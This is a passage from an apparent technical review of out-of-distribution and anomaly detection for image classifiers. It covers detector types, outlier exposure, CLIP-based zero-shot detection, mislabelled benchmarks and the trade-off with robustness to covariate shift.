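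Krumpl and colleagues tested more directly what each score measures. They split the ID images into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong, then measured how well each detector separated the two groups from OOD images and from each other.

| Detector | Correct ID against OOD | Wrong ID against OOD | Correct against wrong ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
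| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM compares statistics of an image's features in many layers with those of ID data. The maximum softmax probability is nearly as good at finding misclassified ID images as at finding OOD ones, as expected from Li and colleagues' objection about label uncertainty. GRAM can't find misclassified ID images at all, yet it detects OOD images just as well whether or not the classifier labels the ID images correctly. The objection therefore applies strongly to softmax scores, less to nearest neighbours and hardly at all to GRAM.

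### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Distance detectors have a different weakness, which is that the classifier may never learn the features that would reveal an OOD input. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537 for dogs. Fur was enough to distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so the network could classify these pictures without learning how cats differ from dogs.

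Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both ID and OOD images. A real detector has no such OOD examples to learn from. The oracle then had to separate new ID and OOD images, using features from four ImageNet networks. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of textures and wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. Even the oracle made errors on the harder datasets, and Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any detector that uses those features. However, the test only shows a limit for linear detectors, and a more flexible detector might use information that the oracle missed.

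The Mahalanobis detector did worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues reduced the features to their 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of variation, which they calculated from ID and OOD images together, and kept the number that gave the best AUROC. This raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, it closed almost the whole gap.

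A small example shows why extra features make detection worse. Suppose one feature averages 0 for ID inputs and 3 for OOD inputs, with a variance of 1 in both groups. The squared distance from the ID average then averages 1 for ID inputs and 10 for OOD inputs. Adding 500 features with the same distribution in both groups, each with a variance of 1, raises these averages to 501 and 510. The difference is still 9, but the squared distance now has a standard deviation of about 32, so the two groups overlap heavily.

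People can't remove the irrelevant features in advance unless they know what the OOD inputs will be like. When Li and colleagues chose the directions in one transformer that best detected ImageNet-OOD, detection of textures and wildlife got worse. Similarly, the feature for smooth surfaces in the worked example helps to detect aeroplanes but would only add noise when detecting foxes.

Combining scores did not solve either problem. Li and colleagues added standardised Mahalanobis and softmax scores, which helped with textures on some networks but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. ViM didn't consistently beat its simpler rivals either. The inventors of CORE argue that its two signals fail almost independently because they use perpendicular parts of the features. Perpendicular directions can still carry related information, though, and the two scores had a correlation of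 0.30 to 0.40. Combining them can rescue an input that one signal misses, but cannot separate a dog from a cat if all their features match. (Li and colleagues make similar criticisms of larger networks and of classifiers with an added "unseen" class.)

They object to ensembles and other measures of epistemic uncertainty because this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, whereas OOD inputs don't become less common. They tested this on a last layer that used ResNet-18 features to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, estimating a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set. With more training data, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

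This result applies most clearly to a last layer with fixed features. In a full network, many settings of the weights may agree on every ID input and still disagree elsewhere, so some disagreement could remain even with unlimited ID data. It may not appear on the OOD inputs that matter, though, because networks trained on the same labels may all ignore the same features.

### The familiarity hypothesis

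In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors based on confidence scores succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network learns features that respond to patterns in its training images, such as ears or wheels. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of these features, so its highest logit is lower.

In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about 10 features above a set level, compared with 6 for images of the other four classes. But the difference might have come from features that described the background rather than the object. To check this, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. They identified the features that depended on the object by blurring only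 the object in each familiar image and recording which features changed.

They then calculated how much each feature lowered the highest logit for images of the held-out objects. For the image with the lowest score, the logit was about 7.5 below its usual level. Features that normally respond to the object and support the predicted class accounted for 6.2 of this drop. Another 1.1 came from features that are normally inactive when the object is present and lower the class's logit when active. Across all 857 images, missing support from familiar features explained nearly all the variation in scores.

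The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when something hides a familiar object. The highest logit separated familiar from unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of 0.671 when the images were clear, but only 0.540 when the familiar objects were blurred. Such a detector can therefore react to a badly degraded picture without having seen examples of degradation, as the moderate version of the claim about prior exposure allows. But it can barely tell a degraded picture of a familiar object from a clear picture of a new one, because both lack familiar features.

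Another prediction was that maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis detector, since each logit uses only the features relevant to its class. It did in all five of Dietterich and Guyer's tests, for example by 0.883 to 0.597 on CIFAR-10. A later comparison by Yang, Kim and Bahk weakens this evidence. MDS++ beat maximum logit on all five networks, even though it scales every input's feature vector to the same length and so discards any general drop in activation. The two studies used different OOD data, but the Mahalanobis detector's weak results may be partly due to how it scales features.

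If detectors respond only to the absence of familiar features, they will overlook a new object beside a familiar one. A dog in the picture activates the usual dog features, so the highest logit stays high whatever else the picture contains. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports a related problem in anomaly detectors that use pretrained features. These detectors consistently miss anomalies made of truly new features that the pretrained network represents poorly. Looking for parts of the input that the familiar features don't explain reduces these misses.

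Some evidence of novelty may reach the features but be lost in the last layer. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out that training gives many features a small weight for any particular class, so unusual values of those features hardly affect that class's logit. Their detector compares the features with the class average both before and after this weighting, and multiplies the similarity by the highest logit. In one illustration, they compared 40 images of an ImageNet class with the unfamiliar images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close (8.96 for the class and 8.14 for the unfamiliar images), but the average COSTARR scores were further apart (0.65 and 0.37). The familiarity hypothesis may therefore be a better description of the logits than of the features.

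Earlier training data can also help when it doesn't include the new classes. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 CIFAR-100 classes and another on those 10 plus 80 more, then tested how well each detected the remaining 10 classes. In both cases, the detector used only the logits of the original 10 classes. The wider training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Images of the new classes still activated fewer features than familiar images did, so the wider training seems to have made the familiar features more specific without removing the detector's dependence on them.

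### The case for using ID data alone

Developers often don't know what OOD inputs their system will meet. Krumpl and colleagues argue that post-hoc detectors are practical because they need no earlier OOD examples and leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. But some of these detectors have adjustable settings, such as ReAct's clipping threshold, and Krumpl and colleagues tuned them on a validation set that included OOD images. A published AUROC can therefore depend on a little exposure to OOD data, even if the detector's formula uses none.

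Li and colleagues accept that these detectors sometimes achieve reasonable results on benchmarks, but object that nothing guarantees such results on the next dataset. A user may still prefer a detector that usually works to none at all, particularly if the expected OOD inputs resemble those in the benchmark. *Beyond the Class Subspace* warns that the methods do worse on medical, satellite and industrial images than on varied collections such as ImageNet.

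Distance-based detectors can also work well when the features separate the classes and the test is sound. *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Balachandran, 2026), describes a flawed test on a collection of scanned documents. The test's creator had labelled memos as OOD, although the network had trained on memos and the detectors' reference data included them. The test therefore penalised detectors for correctly classifying memos as in-distribution. Balachandran removed the memos, retrained the network and repeated the test.

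| Detector | AUROC with memos in the training data | AUROC with memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |

The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.862 to 0.914 when other document types were held out instead. So for these documents, distance from ID data alone was enough to recognise most examples of a new class.

The same method did much worse on messages from online discussion groups. When Balachandran held out a group about Macintosh hardware, every detector that used only ID data scored between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD messages scored 0.88 on that group. The features contained much of the information needed to recognise the new topic, but the ID data alone did not show which features to use.

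## Exposure to examples of anomalies

Training on labelled examples of anomalies can help a detector learn which features to use, as it did for the messages about Macintosh hardware. But developers seldom have examples of every anomaly their system will encounter, so it matters whether training on some kinds of anomaly helps the system detect others. The effect of exposure is also easy to misjudge, because a detector given no labelled anomalies may have been pretrained on data that included them.

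### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be uncertain about inputs that belong to none of their classes. Their method minimises

E_ID[−log p_y(x)] + λ E_out[H(U, p(x′))].

E_ID is an average over ID training examples, and p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y, so this part is the ordinary classification loss. E_out is an average over auxiliary outliers x′. U is the distribution that gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and

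H(U, p(x′)) = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

is the cross-entropy between U and the network's probabilities. It is smallest, at log K, when the network gives every class the same probability. The weight λ was 0.5 in the experiments on images.

In the cat-and-dog example, the aeroplane's logits of 3 and 0 give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If the aeroplane is one of the outliers, its cross-entropy is 1.55, compared with a minimum of log 2, or 0.69. The derivative with respect to each logit is pₖ − 1/K, so training pushes the cat logit down and the dog logit up until they are equal. Training can also change the features, for example by making the feature for cat-like faces respond less when large smooth surfaces are present. The network still has no class for outliers, and the detector flags inputs whose highest class probability is low, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline.

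Hendrycks and colleagues continued training already trained classifiers with outliers added. For house numbers and the two CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR. For the other two datasets, they came from ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-1K. The false-alarm columns give the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

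| Training data | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, with outliers | False alarms, baseline | False alarms, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The researchers kept the outlier and test datasets separate, and some of the test data looked nothing like the outliers. The house-number classifier's training outliers were natural images, yet its false alarm rate on a test with icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. Other test anomalies were probably more familiar, since a large sample of web pictures is likely to include similar scenes and surfaces.

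Results depended heavily on the choice of outliers. When the researchers made outliers by adding noise to ID images, the classifier soon learned to recognise the noise but got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, whereas real images raised it to 0.972. Using more varied outliers also helped. A CIFAR-10 classifier's average precision-recall area was 0.785 with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, 0.851 with 30 and 0.853 with 50. Giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise.

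Outliers can also correct a density model. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the density of an image pixel by pixel, on CIFAR-10. It gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, much as Glow did, and had an AUROC of only 0.158 for detecting them. They then trained it further with the loss

max{0, D − log p(x) + log p(x′)},

where x is an ID image, x′ an outlier and D the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the outlier's log density is lower by at least one unit per pixel. The AUROC for house numbers rose to 0.758, and the average over eight OOD datasets rose from 0.658 to 0.837. The model had not trained on house numbers as outliers, so pictures of other things had taught it something that CIFAR-10 alone had not.

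### How few outliers are enough

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found that a few dozen random pictures can be enough to teach a detector what anomalies are like, even though anomalies can be almost anything. They treated one class of a dataset as normal and the remaining classes as anomalies, and repeated this for each class. The example anomalies used in training were random natural images from outside the test classes.

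Their simplest detector was an ordinary classifier with two labels, normal and outlier. If the two groups have equal weight in training, the best possible classifier gives an image the outlier probability

p(x | outlier) / [p(x | outlier) + p(x | normal)].

This ranks images by the ratio of the two densities, as Bayes' rule requires, but the ratio is correct only for anomalies that resemble the training outliers.

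They also tested a hypersphere classifier, a compromise between this approach and learning from normal data alone. The network turns each image into a list of numbers φ(x). The loss is ‖φ(x)‖² for a normal image and −log(1 − e^(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for an outlier, so training moves normal images towards the origin and outliers away from it. An outlier with ‖φ(x)‖² = 0.1 has a loss of 2.35, whereas one with ‖φ(x)‖² = 3 has a loss of 0.05. Unlike the ordinary classifier, this detector flags images that lie far from the normal data in any direction.

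With all the available outliers, the ordinary classifier had an average AUROC of 0.977 on 30 ImageNet classes, and the hypersphere classifier had 0.973. The best earlier method in the comparison also used outliers but scored 0.857, and the ordinary classifier beat it with only 64 outliers. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier needed 128 outliers to be competitive with the best methods that used only normal data. A follow-up paper, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022), compared the classifier with a stronger method that used only normal data and scored 0.916 on the ImageNet test. The classifier needed about 256 outliers to beat that score.

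Ruff and colleagues suggest that a natural image is so informative because its patterns range from fine textures to large shapes. To test this, they blurred the 64 outliers to remove the fine detail, and detection quickly got worse. But the blur may also have given the classifier an easy way to tell the outliers from the normal images. A network that learns to treat sharp images as normal will miss sharp anomalies, just as the classifier exposed to noisy images learned to recognise only noise.

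Liznerski and colleagues reduced the number of training outliers to one. With the best single outlier for each class, the hypersphere classifier had an AUROC of 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.793 on ten ImageNet classes. With the worst, it scored 0.433 on CIFAR-10, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They found these outliers by searching for the highest and lowest scores on the test data, so a user without test anomalies could not have picked the best one. The hypersphere classifier generally did better than the ordinary classifier when there were very few outliers, up to about 8 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet.

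Random pictures were of little use for finding defects, because a picture of a truck shows little about what a scratched screw looks like. On MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured goods, adding more random pictures barely changed the results. Even with all of them, the hypersphere classifier scored about 0.70 and the ordinary classifier 0.66, while a method that used pretrained features without outlier exposure scored about 0.99. Detectors needed more outliers when the normal data combined many classes and only one class was anomalous.

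### Anomalies of the wrong kind

A developer may have real anomalies from past operation, all of one or two kinds. Training on them can make a detector worse at finding other kinds. In an invented example, normal data have two independent features, each following N(0,1). A developer trains a classifier to separate these data from anomalies centred on (3, 0) with the same spread. The best classifier uses only the first feature. A detector trained only on the normal data instead uses distance from the origin. The table gives the share of anomalies each one catches when it wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs.

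| Centre of test anomalies | Distance from normal data | Classifier trained on anomalies at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 77% | 91% |
| (0, 3) | 77% | 5% |
| (−3, 0) | 77% | almost 0% |

Exposure to one kind of anomaly improved detection of that kind, but the classifier did no better than chance on a second kind and worse than chance on a third.

*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) reports milder versions of this effect in neural networks. It compares detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one class of labelled anomalies. Its main example pairs Deep SVDD, which learns to map normal data close to a fixed point, with Deep SAD, which also pushes labelled anomalies away from that point.

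One test used Fashion-MNIST, with tops as the normal class. When the labelled anomalies were shirts, which look like tops, Deep SAD caught more pullovers than Deep SVDD did. For classes unlike shirts, such as boots, it caught about as many or significantly fewer. When the labelled anomalies were trainers, it caught at least 80% of trainers, sandals, boots and bags, and detection of the other classes hardly changed.

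The effect was larger for recordings of misused radio spectrum. After training on one kind of misuse that resembled normal signals, the detector caught more than 93% of that kind and of a close variant, up from almost none, but its detection of two other kinds fell by more than 50%. Ye and colleagues report similar patterns for six detectors and three datasets. They suggest that labelled anomalies close to the normal data change the scores more, and unevenly. Using more varied labelled anomalies helped but did not remove the problem. Training with both shirts and trainers as labelled anomalies improved detection of most classes but worsened detection of trousers, however the researchers weighted the two.

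These losses are consistent with the gains from outlier exposure, because a random sample of web pictures differs from the normal data in many ways, whereas shirts differ from tops in only a few. The hypersphere classifier belongs to the same family as Deep SAD, so keeping a term that pulls normal data together does not by itself prevent such losses.

### A class for everything else

A developer could instead give the classifier an extra label for inputs that belong to none of the other classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as training examples for an extra "unseen" class. They then tested the network on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes.

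The network recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unseen, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Neither cups nor skyscrapers have fur, so the training data did not teach the network to distinguish porcupines from other small furry animals. In this test, exposure helped mainly with anomalies similar to those in the training data, much as the strong version of the claim about prior exposure predicts.

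Two classes of outliers are a severe test, though, given how much Hendrycks and colleagues gained by using 30 classes instead of ten. Li and colleagues measured similarity by comparing class names with a language model, so "mouse" might be rated as close to "keyboard" even though the pictures show animals. They argue that an "anything else" class works only if developers can choose examples that represent what the system will encounter, and that this is often unrealistic. They raise a similar objection to outlier exposure. In their test, it improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, and it reduced the classifier's accuracy.

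### Pretraining as hidden exposure

Many detectors start from a network already trained on a large, general collection of images. This broad exposure can help even if the collection contains none of the anomalies in the test, as in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 extra classes. But a large collection may also contain those anomalies.

Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those that classified ImageNet more accurately were generally also better at detecting OOD images, although the relationship was weaker among the most accurate. Some of the best networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the test set ImageNet-OOD was drawn. Their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply, with almost no change in accuracy. The test set counted as OOD for these networks because its classes were absent from the final stage of training, but they had already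 been trained on images from the same source.

Scale reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. With the maximum softmax probability, the FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 83% for ResNet-18 to 56% for a very large version of DINOv2, pretrained on images from across the internet. Even with this network's features, the oracle that Li and colleagues trained on labelled ID and OOD images had an AUROC below 0.95, and the best detector without OOD labels did worse than the oracle at every scale they tested. The larger network had learned more of the features that separate the two groups, but detectors without OOD labels did not make full use of them.

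### Detecting anomalies by name

CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, lets users describe anomalies without supplying pictures of them. Liznerski and colleagues describe a method by Fort and colleagues (2021) that gives CLIP the names of both ID and OOD classes. For the cat-and-dog task, a user might list "cat" and "dog" as ID, and "aeroplane" and "fox" as OOD. The detector can then flag a picture if CLIP assigns most of the probability to the OOD names.

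The user does not need pictures of aeroplanes or foxes but does need to know that they might turn up. The names are a form of exposure to anomalies that comes from the user's knowledge instead of a training set. A picture of a ladder matches none of the four names, so the result depends on which name CLIP scores as closest.

Liznerski and colleagues removed the need to name the anomalies. Their detector compares an image with two phrases, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of something". If s₁ and s₂ are the image's similarities to these phrases, the anomaly score is

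e^(100 s₂) / (e^(100 s₁) + e^(100 s₂)).

For example, a cat picture with similarities of 0.27 and 0.24 would score 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. An aeroplane picture with similarities of 0.19 and 0.23 would score 0.98. Researchers call the detector "zero-shot" because it uses no pictures from the task, normal or anomalous.

The table compares four detectors from the study according to the data each had received. The score is the average AUROC when one class is treated as normal and the rest as anomalies.

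| Exposure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 30 classes | Bird species | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images only (Deep SVDD) | 0.648 | 0.611 | 0.590 | 0.976 |
| Normal images and outliers (ordinary classifier) | 0.961 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.984 |
| Broad pretraining and a class name (CLIP) | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.590 |
| Broad pretraining, normal images and outliers (CLIP) | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.960 |

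Deep SVDD is a weak example of learning from normal images alone, since the best such method trained from scratch scored 0.943 on CIFAR-10. Zero-shot CLIP still did better on the photographs in the table, but it did far worse on handwritten digits than Deep SVDD, which had trained only on normal digits. Broad exposure could therefore replace normal examples for common kinds of photograph but not for digits.

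CLIP was pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, so an aeroplane that is new to the task is unlikely to be new to the network. Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They cite a check in which CLIP's creators removed pretraining data that overlapped with their tests and found little change in performance on average. This makes it less likely that CLIP succeeded by memorising the test images, but it doesn't show how well CLIP would detect an unfamiliar anomaly, meaning a kind of object absent from its pretraining data.

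WinCLIP, introduced in 2023, applies the zero-shot approach to industrial inspection. It compares the whole image and small windows within it with phrases that describe the product as flawless or damaged. These phrases rely on a person's knowledge of how products can go wrong, and CLIP learned during pretraining to associate words like "damaged" with how damage looks. AnomalyCLIP, a later method, has direct exposure to anomalies because it trains on labelled defects in other products. It still counts as zero-shot because it has no examples of the product under inspection.

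### When a test mislabels familiar data

Prior exposure can also make a good detector look useless. In the flawed test that counted familiar memos as OOD, Balachandran evaluated a detector that switches off parts of the network's attention in 25 patterns. It takes 77 measurements of how the network responds and calculates their Mahalanobis distance from the measurements for normal documents. Its AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing, because it ranked memos as more normal than the other documents in the test.

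Removing memos from both the network's training data and the detector's reference raised the AUROC to 0.911. With the original network, the AUROC was 0.936 when the OOD class was advertisements, which the network had never trained on.

Balachandran proposes a warning sign for this mistake: a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples separates them almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.95), but no detector that uses only ID data reaches 0.65. In tests with image classifiers, this rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate mistakes and raised one false alarm in 32 correct set-ups. Among 24 standard pairs of image datasets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD, which is a hard pair and not a mistake. However, with the document network's ordinary features, it flagged the original mistake in only two of five runs, so the rule is less dependable than it appears from the image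 tests.

The image tests also separated the effect of the network's exposure from that of the detector's. For each of the 20 deliberate mistakes, Balachandran kept the same network, which had trained on the supposed OOD class, and changed only the detector's reference data. The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78 with that class in the reference data, and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. Detectors could flag a class the network had trained on, but usually failed to when their reference data included it as normal.

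## Flagging unfamiliar inputs or handling them correctly

A network can deal with an unfamiliar input by flagging it as unfamiliar or by classifying it correctly. Researchers call the second ability OOD generalisation, which means staying accurate on inputs that differ from the training data. For example, a good classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a cat as a cat. The two aims can conflict, because a network that learns to ignore a change such as blur may discard the evidence a detector would use to recognise it.

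### How ignoring a change hides it

Suppose a hospital trains a network to diagnose chest X-rays, and some of its scanners produce grainy images. To make the network robust, the developers add random grain to the training images and leave the diagnosis labels unchanged. If this works perfectly, a grainy X-ray produces the same features as a clean one. Any score calculated from those features then has the same distribution for both kinds of image, so its AUROC for detecting grain is 0.5.

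Li and colleagues point out that developers build some of this invariance into the network itself. A convolutional network, for example, processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. They conclude that using a classifier's predictions to detect covariate shift conflicts with designing the classifier to generalise.

Ignoring grain can also change how well a detector recognises other unfamiliar inputs. In an invented example, X-rays have two independent features, grain and shape, each following N(0,1) for normal images. One detector measures the distance from the average in both features, and the other ignores grain. The table gives the share of images each detector flags.

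| Image | Average grain and shape | Using both features | Ignoring grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal X-ray | (0, 0) | 5% | 5% |
| Grainy X-ray of a familiar disease | (3, 0) | 77% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar disease that changes shapes | (0, 3) | 77% | 85% |
| Unfamiliar disease that looks like grain | (3, 0) | 77% | 5% |

Ignoring grain helps the detector find the disease that changes shapes, because grain is irrelevant to that disease. But the detector then misses a disease that shows up as fine speckles. With only these two features, no detector could both flag that disease and accept ordinary grain.

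The conflict is strongest for detectors that use only the classifier's final features or logits. Earlier layers of the network may still respond to grain, and a separate program could measure it in the image itself.

### The cost of flagging a correct diagnosis

Suppose the network reads 1,000 grainy X-rays and diagnoses 900 correctly. A detector flags 80% of the X-rays, whether or not the diagnosis is right. A radiologist reviews every flagged image and corrects any mistake.

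| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 720 unnecessary reviews | 80 mistakes corrected |
| Not flagged | 180 correct diagnoses | 20 mistakes missed |

The hospital needs ten reviews for each mistake it corrects. The developers then retrain the network, which now gets 990 of the 1,000 right, but the detector still flags 80% of them.

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
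|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 792 unnecessary reviews | 8 mistakes corrected |
| Not flagged | 198 correct diagnoses | 2 mistakes missed |

Each corrected mistake now takes 100 reviews. Flagging an image is worthwhile if

chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of a review.

If catching one mistake is worth 50 reviews, the hospital should flag images with more than a 2% chance of a mistake. Flagging grainy X-rays was therefore justified before the retraining, when the chance was 10%, but not afterwards, when it was 1%. The detector's ability to recognise grain did not change.

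AUROC does not account for these consequences. If a benchmark labels grainy X-rays as OOD, all 800 flags count as correct in both cases. If it labels them as ID, all 800 count as false alarms, even the 80 that led to a corrected mistake.

### What a detector should flag

Some researchers want detectors to flag only semantic shift, because the network has no correct label for an input from a new class. They think a classifier should learn to handle covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues follow this approach in their full-spectrum tests, which count altered pictures of familiar classes as ID. Li and colleagues take a similar position on mild shifts, arguing that many users would rather have a system that handles noisy images, or images from another hospital, than one that only flags them.

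Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that some covariate shifts make the task impossible. An X-ray may be too grainy for anyone to diagnose, even though the list of possible diagnoses is the same, and the network may still give a confident answer. They argue that the detector should flag such an image even if the answer happens to be right, because a lucky guess is not a reliable diagnosis. They also accept that corruption ranges from harmless to disabling, with no agreed boundary between the two.

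Their evidence comes from networks that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. The training photographs had no ink on them, and accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on photographs with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink. The photographs with ink show different lesions from the ones without, so harder cases could explain some of the difference. The test also counts every photograph with ink as OOD, including those that the network still classifies correctly. Given the argument about lucky guesses, a correct label doesn't show whether the network could read the image.

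A third view is that a detector should look for the model's own errors, whatever causes them. Guérin and colleagues take this position in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023). The table compares what the three views imply for the X-ray network.

| Input | Semantic shift only | Also shifts that make the task impossible | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X-ray, wrong diagnosis | Accept | Accept | Flag |
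| Readable grainy X-ray, right diagnosis | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Readable grainy X-ray, wrong diagnosis | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Unreadable X-ray, right by luck | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Unreadable X-ray, wrong diagnosis | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Disease absent from training | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The dispute over lucky guesses mostly disappears if the detector is meant to predict the chance of an error instead of the error itself. If an unreadable X-ray has two equally likely diagnoses, a guess has a 50% chance of being wrong, far above the hospital's limit of 2%, so the hospital should flag the X-ray even if the guess turns out to be right. The type of shift then matters only as evidence of how likely the network is to be wrong.

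The chance that a network's prediction is wrong is hard to estimate for unfamiliar inputs. The network's confidence can reveal mistakes on in-distribution images, but it may also be high for new classes. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, the GRAM score detected new classes but not mistakes on in-distribution images. A system that needs to catch both may have to use two scores.

The choice of target also affects which detector appears best. Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC, averaged over 21 detectors, was about 10 percentage points lower when the classifier had misclassified the ID images. The detectors tended to confuse these images with OOD inputs, which is a fault in a detector meant to find new classes but useful in one meant to find errors.

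### Are better classifiers better detectors?

Many researchers have assumed that improving a classifier's accuracy also improves detection. Krumpl and colleagues trace this belief to several studies, including Vaze and colleagues (2022), which found that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar classes were also better at open-set recognition. But these studies varied the network's architecture, and some also varied the training data. A larger network might do better on both measures without higher accuracy causing better detection.

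Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem because their 56 ResNet-50s shared an architecture and training data and differed mainly in how they were trained. The eight OOD datasets ranged from unfamiliar objects that resemble ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images that test for problems such as sensor failures. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare each network's accuracy with its AUROC across the 21 detectors. The correlation is 1 if the two measures put the networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if there is no overall trend.

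| Networks | Rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|
| Up to the baseline accuracy of 76.19% | 0.38 |
| At or above the baseline | −0.082 |
| All | 0.04 |

Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the baseline, a ResNet-50 with its original training recipe. Above that level, it declined very slightly, with a correlation of −0.082, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank.

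Another possible explanation for the improvement below the baseline is adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. Most of the networks in that range were trained this way. According to Krumpl and colleagues, adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and shrinks the differences between logits. It may therefore have caused both the low accuracy and the poor detection.

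In Li and colleagues' comparison of 54 networks, the link between accuracy and detection likewise weakened above about 75% accuracy.

### Why stronger training can weaken detection

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods that stop a network from fitting its training images too closely. MixUp, for example, trains the network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions, while CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The researchers found that such methods compress the features and narrow the range of the highest logits, so that ID and OOD images overlap more.

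Blended labels keep the logits in the cat-and-dog classifier from growing too large. With an ordinary label of "cat", the loss keeps falling as the cat logit rises further above the dog logit. With a blend of 60% cat and 40% dog, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and increases if the gap grows beyond that.

Smaller logits do not harm detection by themselves. Halving every logit leaves the images in the same order, so the AUROC of the maximum logit doesn't change. Detection gets worse when the ID and OOD logits move closer together relative to their spread. Suppose the highest logits follow normal distributions, as in this invented example:

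| Training | Average, ID | Average, OOD | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.827 |
| Every logit halved | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.827 |
| ID and OOD closer together | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.681 |

The effect also depends on the detector. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, the decline was large for ReAct and SCALE, which rely on particular patterns of activation, and negligible for GRAM. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either alone. Only the category of OOD data accounted for more, at 34%. For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours and GRAM.

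These results are only indirect evidence about the conflict between detection and OOD generalisation, because accuracy was measured on ordinary ImageNet images. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Miller and colleagues, which found that networks with higher ID accuracy also tend to be more accurate under covariate shift. If that holds for these 56 networks, the best training methods improved generalisation but made detection slightly worse on average.

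### The accuracy cost of outlier exposure

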